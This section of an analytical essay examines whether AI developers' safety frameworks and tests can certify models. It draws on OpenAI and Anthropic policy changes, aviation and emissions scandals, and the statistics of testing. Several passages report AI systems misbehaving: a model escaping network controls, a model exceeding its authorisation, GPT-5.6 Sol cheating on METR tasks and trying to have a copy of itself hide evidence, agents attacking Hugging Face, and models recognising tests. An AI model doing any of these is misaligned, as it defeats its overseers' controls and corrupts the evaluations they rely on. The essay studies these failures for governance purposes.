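OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. It reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even while developing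 it. In hacking, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

OpenAI sets thresholds for its automated tests in advance. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test, a set of 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. The threshold was 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of 36 virologists had reached, and Astra scored 56%. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level, if refusals to answer count as correct, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology.

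OpenAI's leadership appoints an advisory group of staff, which weighs the marks with other evidence and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with a pause in any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, partly because of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's largest planned training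 run stayed on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to take over the computer running the browser. In the same post, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It began the release two days later, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

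The Critical level was an independent criterion because OpenAI had published the definition more than a year earlier and Astra might not have met it. The finding also placed extra burdens on OpenAI, including close monitoring of the model's work, which the company estimated would add about 20% to the computing power involved. A company has less reason to invent a finding that delays its product than one that speeds it up, although calling a model "too dangerous for ordinary safeguards" may also advertise its abilities.

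The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient has much weaker support. In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met "a Critical standard", and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 18 August, 11 days after OpenAI first announced that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. So OpenAI was working out what safeguards a Critical model needed while it prepared one for release.

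OpenAI did publish some evidence about the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Sol attacked decoy systems in 56% of attempts when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Astra did better than Sol, but no published rule set how much better it had to be, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether an 85% refusal rate would also have been enough.

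Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development either. It continued smaller-scale work on Astra in August under stricter controls, which isn't a halt in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could answer that it hadn't yet found Astra to be Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it did. The wording of the promise allows both readings. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 text, had already objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

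OpenAI went further with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the October public release of the model, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Earlier that month, a model in training had got around OpenAI's network controls and gained limited internet access. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

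Shelving a new flagship model is expensive, and no licensing law required it, so the episode is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the published framework can stop one. The framework's 2025 text sets no limit on how often a model may exceed its authority, so a reader could not have used it to predict the decision or to work out what test result would reverse it.

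### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic faced a harder case in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for doing AI research. Under the policy then in force, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic would then have to describe the most immediate risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them.

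Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. It had promised such reports for models clearly more capable than the previous one, so that safety wouldn't depend entirely on the disputed threshold. This is a sensible way to treat a borderline result, since wrongly deciding that a model is below the threshold does less damage if the company takes many of the precautions anyway.

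Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. A model now crosses the research threshold only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as expected and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. A model that could do every junior researcher's job would no longer cross it. Another threshold, for AI systems with enough access and ability to sabotage their surroundings, partly overlaps with this one.

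Anthropic reworded the research threshold in April and again in July. The July version specified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows, perhaps because other sources of progress have run out. Anthropic explained that progress might then simply continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway improvement. This is a fair account of the threshold's purpose, but Anthropic conceded in the same note that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also wrote both clarifications itself, even though it is the company that has to apply the threshold.

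Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. The chief executive and a designated safety official approve the report and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board must approve it too, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

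The recommended safeguards are mostly arguments. For models that could stand in for the few experts able to design new biological weapons, a developer should make a "strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree about what makes an argument good enough. In 2024 it abandoned tests fixed in advance, partly because such tests might miss new dangers and partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Those are real drawbacks, but without fixed tests an outsider can't name a result that would oblige Anthropic to stop.

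### The promises that changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. It then rewrote that commitment, separating what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declined to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic defended the change as the answer to a collective problem. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if the careful ones paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The careful ones would also fall behind and lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic granted that this situation hadn't yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

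The argument is worth taking seriously because a pause that only sent customers to a less careful company could make a catastrophe more likely. But every developer has rivals and can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also makes money if its argument is right, which is a reason for someone else to check it.

For a buyer, this mainly changes what a release decision means. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level. It may now release a model that poses significant risks if it believes the benefits justify them and the model adds little to the risks from other companies' models. Anthropic promises to say publicly when it considers a model's own risk significant. Still, a hospital that took "released under our safety policy" to mean "acceptably safe" could be badly misled.

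Anthropic has kept part of the old commitment. It will delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, but lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It can pause in other circumstances too, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

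OpenAI had changed its own rules the year before. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk one if a rival already had. The 2023 limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the first change was smaller than it sounds. To use the exception for rivals, OpenAI must confirm that the rival released a critical-risk model without comparable safeguards, announce that it is adjusting its own safeguards, keep them stronger than the rival's, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI made the announcement, but only OpenAI judges the overall risk.

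### Whether a company can bind itself

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a promise to oneself is not binding, because the person who makes it can also release themselves from it. He was writing about kings and their own laws, but a company that can rewrite its safety policy with its board's approval is in much the same position.

However, a criterion can be independent without obliging anyone to do anything. A runner who announces that she will finish a marathon in four hours can fail, even though she chose the target. If she says five hours at the 20th mile, anyone who heard the first announcement will know that she changed the target. A company's criterion can be independent in this way if the company publishes it before the verdict, words it so that a model could fail, changes it only publicly, and lets somebody else check the result.

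Anthropic's 2023 policy contained at least one rule specific enough to reveal a breach. It required a round of tests every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic reported that it had been three days late. The delay was minor, but the same rule would also expose longer ones. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. The reason is plausible, and because Anthropic published it, readers can judge whether it justifies the change.

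Publishing a change to the criteria isn't enough if the company makes it just before applying them. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to its systems, from the list of potential model thieves that its stricter security standard had to protect against. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the guardrails, and that few employees could steal a model. Even if that is right, outsiders had little time to object to the change.

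A company can avoid much of this suspicion by reporting results under both the old and the new rule. OpenAI did something close to this in Astra's system card. The company was replacing two of its three biology tests for the Critical level, but it published Astra's results on the old tests one last time.

Companies do worst on the condition that someone outside checks their work. Anthropic commissions a yearly third-party review, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its verdicts were right. An outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if Anthropic both finds that a model has crossed the research threshold and cuts important information from the public version. Under OpenAI's framework, outside testing depends on whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and whether suitable testers are available.

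| Criterion | Public beforehand? | Could a model or company fail it? | Open about changes? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Yes | Yes, though "many" systems is vague | Yes | At OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model | No | Not clearly | It announced a rewrite | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic must judge the cause of faster progress | Yes | Only in some cases |
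| Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads | Yes | Only if Anthropic believes it leads | Yes | None required |

The privacy certifier TRUSTe shows what an outside check can add. It told the public that it rechecked the websites carrying its seal every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000. Although it had written the rule itself, it could still be held liable for misleading people about whether it followed the rule. The commission could bring the case because records can show whether a check took place every year, whereas a promise to "sufficiently minimize" something would have been much harder to enforce.

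California's 2025 transparency law requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and to explain any material change within 30 days. But the frameworks people usually quote aren't necessarily the ones the state might enforce. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of its approach to the legal requirements in California and Europe. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents. A buyer who wants to know which promises might be enforceable should therefore ask for these documents.

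### The 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when outsiders write the criteria but the manufacturer's staff apply them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long delegated much of the checking to employees of the companies that build them. Engineers employed by Boeing approved many parts of its 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

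The FAA's rules were public and specific, but they were stricter for more dangerous failures. A catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

Boeing had evidence against that assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, a result he considered catastrophic. The committee found that some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue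 pressure.

The FAA had good reasons to delegate to Boeing's engineers. They knew the aircraft better than a government office could, and flying had become far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on people like them. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but gave the FAA more control over who does the work. An AI developer can make the same case about expertise, since few outsiders know its models as well as its staff do.

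Boeing's rating of MCAS determined which requirements applied to it, much as OpenAI's decision on whether a model is Critical does, or Anthropic's on whether one has crossed the research threshold. If a model should have been classified as Critical, an outside reviewer who checks only that the company met the requirements for a High model will miss the error. The reviewer needs to repeat the classification and see any results that the company's staff set aside.

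AI companies are under less control than Boeing was, because they also write the definitions. The public was also better protected from the 737 MAX than it is from AI systems because regulators around the world could ground the plane after the second crash without Boeing's agreement.

### Rules that companies write together

If one company can't be careful alone, the obvious remedy is for the companies to agree on rules. Anthropic's policy similarly states that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it states, standards bodies or auditors might do this voluntarily.

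In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that was a step towards common rules. Besides using an outside auditor or evaluator, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, NPR reported. They also promised internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

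Its supporters can point out that six competitors accepted the same commitments at once, though no American law required it. A public promise also gives journalists, employees and customers something to hold a company to. But a promise to hire an auditor doesn't require the company to pass the audit, so it could receive a damning report, release the model anyway and claim to have kept its word. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms to their evaluators, and that changing this would take laws that require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

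Earlier promises give some idea of what to expect. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House, including outside testing of their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. On average they earned about half the available points. OpenAI did best with 83%, but the average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. The low scores show that the public often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, but they don't prove that the promises were broken, because companies may do more about security than they disclose.

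Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also reportedly planning a joint standards body. Such a body could make it harder for a company to use the excuse that being careful would only put it behind, since its closest rivals would face the same rules. It would also have people who understand the models, expertise that the California Chamber of Commerce doubted a seven-member public commission could offer. But the founders would all benefit from rules that they already meet and that smaller competitors find expensive. They might also break antitrust law if they agreed to delay products together.

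Other industries have written their own safety criteria, with very different results. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and presents comparisons of them to the companies' chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited the institute with much of the industry's later improvement. The companies knew that another accident anywhere could ruin all of them, and their insurer took account of the institute's ratings.

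American chemical manufacturers adopted the Responsible Care programme after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections or serious penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that the programme's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined to hide poor performance behind the programme's reputation, much as untrustworthy websites could with TRUSTe's seal.

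AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's motives, since the breach of Hugging Face brought scrutiny to OpenAI's competitors as well. But Rees also stressed that the institute could turn to a federal regulator with the power to shut a plant down. When managers at the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania ignored the institute's warnings for years, the regulator closed the plant in 1987, and the institute then pressed the owner's board until senior executives left. A standards body for AI would need someone with similar power over a founding member that wanted to release a model despite failing the body's tests.

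## Testing against the criteria

Even a public authority that could shut down an AI company would need tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones. An unsafe model can pass because the testers ran too few trials or measured the wrong thing, or because the model behaved differently during the test. Running more trials helps only with the first of these problems.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 uses on average. It has a 99.9% chance of getting through one trial without a failure, a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 and a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. A tester who sees 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore say that a model this bad would have had at most a 5% chance of that result.

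The same reasoning gives a general rule. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The figure of 300,000 prescriptions for DoseCheck's hospital comes from this rule, since 3/300,000 is one in 100,000.

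A model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If people use the model ten million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day it allows, at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
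| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely it was, before testing, that the model was safe, as in the hospital's calculation with Bayes' rule. The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 trials can't show that.

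A single failure in 10,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. After the developer fixes the fault, only fresh trials can bring the bound back down to 3 in 10,000. Repeating the same 10,000 trials without a failure isn't enough, because the developer designed the fix with one of them in mind.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, a model that handles a scenario well once will probably handle it well every time. In the worst case, the 10,000 trials are only as informative as 100 independent ones, and the model could still fail up to 300,000 times a day. Random trials also don't resemble use by criminals. Perhaps only one prompt in a billion gets past a model's guardrails, so random trials would almost never include it, but a criminal will look for that prompt and then use it every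 time. For misuse, measuring how long a skilled team needs to get past the guardrails is more informative.

### Failure rates too low to test

For the most serious harms, people want failure rates far below those in the table. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

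Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target. But the last faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

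They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run quickly. If a computer gets one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Language models partly fit this exception because testers can run many copies at once. At ten seconds each, 30 million trials would take 1,000 copies about three and a half days. But someone would then have to judge 30 million answers, and running more trials wouldn't help if an automated judge always missed one kind of dangerous answer.

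In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an observer should expect after software has run for a period without failing. If she knew nothing about the software beforehand, the chance that it runs another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion more, she would need to have already observed a billion failure-free hours.

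An observer who already had good reason to trust the software could claim more. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million hours must practically have believed that figure before she started. A developer might point out that its last ten models were all safe. On the same assumption of initial ignorance, that record gives the next model an 11 in 12 chance of being safe, provided it resembles the old ones in every way that matters.

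Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a user of such software has to accept limited confidence, do without the software, or settle for a less demanding requirement and defend it openly as a political choice about acceptable risk. They never proposed a number beyond which testing fails, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) they complained that even sympathetic readers had credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They also observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible since 1993, and that doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the rule for marking answers are trustworthy, as has happened in recent AI testing.

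### Whether the test measures the right thing

A publisher that hires editors by typing speed can measure speed perfectly and still hire bad editors. The test lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. More trials would only measure typing speed more precisely.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down to 445 benchmarks by keyword, by an automated screen and by hand. Twenty-nine experts then examined these benchmarks.

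About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts with no agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they are meant to measure qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of all benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

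One of the review's examples shows how a reasonable test can mislead. Some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with large, awkward ones.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. They also describe academic benchmarks published up to 2024, while AI companies rely partly on private tests that may be better or worse. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks specifically, found similar weaknesses. Only 38% of the benchmarks tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. And 68% tested a single question and answer at a time, although people who misuse a model can keep trying over a long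 conversation.

Safety is harder to test than arithmetic partly because people disagree about what it requires. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks measure qualities that depend on values and context. Explaining how a poison works is appropriate for a medical student, but perhaps not for someone who has just described a plan to kill a neighbour. If a test counts every refusal as safe, a model can get full marks by refusing both people, or by refusing every question about chemistry.

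Averaging benchmark scores can hide a model's weakness on one of them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a study of one safety test, notes that the HELM Safety suite averages five benchmarks into a single number, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. A model that scores 100% on four of them and 50% on the fifth would average 90%, the same as a model that scores 90% on all five. A buyer who cares most about the fifth benchmark would want to see that score separately.

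### A coding test that rejected correct answers

A test can also fail because answers are marked wrongly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about 18 months to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real fault in open-source software, and a model succeeds if its fix passes hidden automated checks. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024, when three experts reviewed each candidate problem to remove unfair ones.

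By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair failed if it gave the function any other name.

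OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. Its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce specific details of problems or repairs from memory. Gemini did so when given only a problem's reference number.

Unfair checks make a model look less able than it is, and memorised answers make it look more able. Memorised answers matter more to a buyer of programming tools, because the bugs in her own code won't have been in the training data. A certifier who refuses models above some level of ability should worry more about unfair checks, which could let a dangerously capable model stay under the limit.

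OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test for its models' slower progress, but it published examples that any programmer can check, and it had helped to build the set it was criticising. The 59.4% figure covers only problems its model had trouble with, where unfair checks were likely to be common. Even so, 82 flawed problems would be about 16% of the whole set.

The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its problems are broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. Meanwhile, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the set. This is possible because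 some of the checks accepted incomplete repairs.

Programming ought to be one of the easier skills to test, because code either works or doesn't. Expert review still missed these flaws, and people found them only by rechecking individual answers. A certifier can do the same before relying on a benchmark, by having specialists grade a random sample of passes and failures by hand.

### Three results for one model

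METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a verdict can depend on how the test is marked. METR gives a model programming tasks, records how long skilled people take to do them, and estimates the length of task that the model would complete half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, there were more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

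Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defined as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the hidden checks tested. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

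The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical certifier that refuses any model with a time horizon above 40 hours (a working week), a limit nobody has set.

| How the cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
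| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fail |

According to Transformer, 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The model behaved the same way in all three rows, so there was no result to certify until somebody chose a scoring rule.

There is a reason for each rule. An employer should count cheating as failure, because a program that copies the expected answer is useless when there is no answer to copy. Someone worried about hacking may see the cheating as skill, since the model found and exploited weaknesses that the testers had overlooked. But finding a shortcut doesn't show that the model could have done the task properly, so the highest figure probably overstates its ability as a programmer. Discarding the attempts, which sounds neutral, left METR with no data for several of the long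 tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the interval is so wide.

Before it tested Sol, METR already had a standard rule of counting cheating as failure. That rule is an independent criterion in the sense used here, and applying it gives a definite answer of 11.3 hours. A certifier that calculated all three figures before picking a rule could have reached either verdict. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement of what Sol could do.

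Fixing the rule in advance kept METR from choosing a convenient answer, but it couldn't make the answer valid. The rule worked well enough for models that rarely cheated. When a model cheated often, the figure depended heavily on how much cheating METR detected, because undetected cheating counted as success. METR also thought that the wording of instructions could affect how often a model cheats. A certifier can prepare for this by stating beforehand how much cheating would void a test, so that the possible outcomes are pass, fail and "no valid result".

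METR still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level for models that improve AI. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in what models can do. The conclusion may well have been right, but it was an expert judgement from several kinds of evidence, and a safety case would have to set out and defend that judgement.

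### Systems that recognise a test

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to hide it, the monitoring would probably catch worse behavior too. But METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR had seen Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had told METR about cases where Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

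People can learn about ordinary use from a test only if the system behaves in much the same way in both. A system that can tell the two apart may behave differently, even if it has no plan to do so. Learner drivers check their mirrors more often with an examiner in the car, and a model may similarly have learned during training to give its most careful answers to certain kinds of question.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 clean trials, only the 1,000 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves when it detects no test. The rule-of-three bound therefore rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or from 3,000 failures a day to 30,000. If the model recognises a share r of n clean trials, the bound is about 3/(n(1 − r)). If it recognises all of them, an unsafe model passes as easily as a safe one, and the certificate has a likelihood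 ratio of 1 however many trials there were.

The testers usually don't know r. They can look for signs that a model has detected a test, for example in its written reasoning, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. NPR reported that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that the company is losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

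A model that breaks into a well-defended computer during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it noticed the test. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it recognized the test and held back. Test recognition therefore mainly weakens evidence that a model can't or won't do something, which is the evidence most important to a safety certificate.

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by copying real use. The hospital using DoseCheck could feed it last month's prescriptions in the same format and at the same speed as new ones, so that nothing would distinguish the test from real use. Rare and dangerous situations are much harder to copy. No responsible tester will give a model a real opportunity to disable a hospital, and an imitation hospital may contain clues that it is fake.

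Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is difficult to be sure test results reveal much beyond the test setting. He also thought there was fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. These remarks are compatible, because a certifier may have good evidence about today's models but lose the means to collect the same evidence about later ones.

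### The cars that knew the test

American regulators tested cars' exhaust fumes in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected this test from details such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

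Regulators reached the wrong verdicts even though they had set a public, precise emissions limit in advance and the instruments measured exhaust accurately. The verdicts were wrong because regulators inferred cars' emissions on the road from tests on laboratory rollers. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35.

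Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas an AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July seem mainly to have been trying to learn how they were scored.

One lesson is to measure AI systems in actual use as well, which developers can do by monitoring live traffic. But a few road tests were enough partly because the cars broke the limit on nearly every journey. A model that does something terrible once in ten million uses would probably do nothing wrong in a trial of similar size. Live monitoring is best at catching frequent faults and, like any other test, needs a very large number of uses to be likely to catch a rare one.

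### Whether any finite test can certify an AI system

Some people have concluded from these difficulties that certification is impossible. In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay published by the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, Depp argues that no finite set of tests can establish that a model will never behave unacceptably with unknown users, tools and prompts. He concludes that companies should test continuously and that governments shouldn't turn a test into a licence.

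The premise is true, but it applies equally to things that governments do license. Depp acknowledges that clinical trials can't prove a drug is safe for every patient, and he says approval "manages uncertainty". His premise rules out certifying that a system will never fail, but not certifying that it will fail at most once in 100,000 prescriptions on adult wards in 2027. His case against licensing therefore has to rest on his other arguments, such as the cost to small companies and the risk that people will mistake a licence for a guarantee.

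Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, offers a mathematical version of the claim. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, first posted in March 2026. It considers procedures that look at an AI system and declare it aligned or unaligned, and it describes three things we might want from one:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned system, where "aligned" covers every possible input.
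- Tractability: it finishes in reasonable time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these but never all three, and gives two theorems in support.

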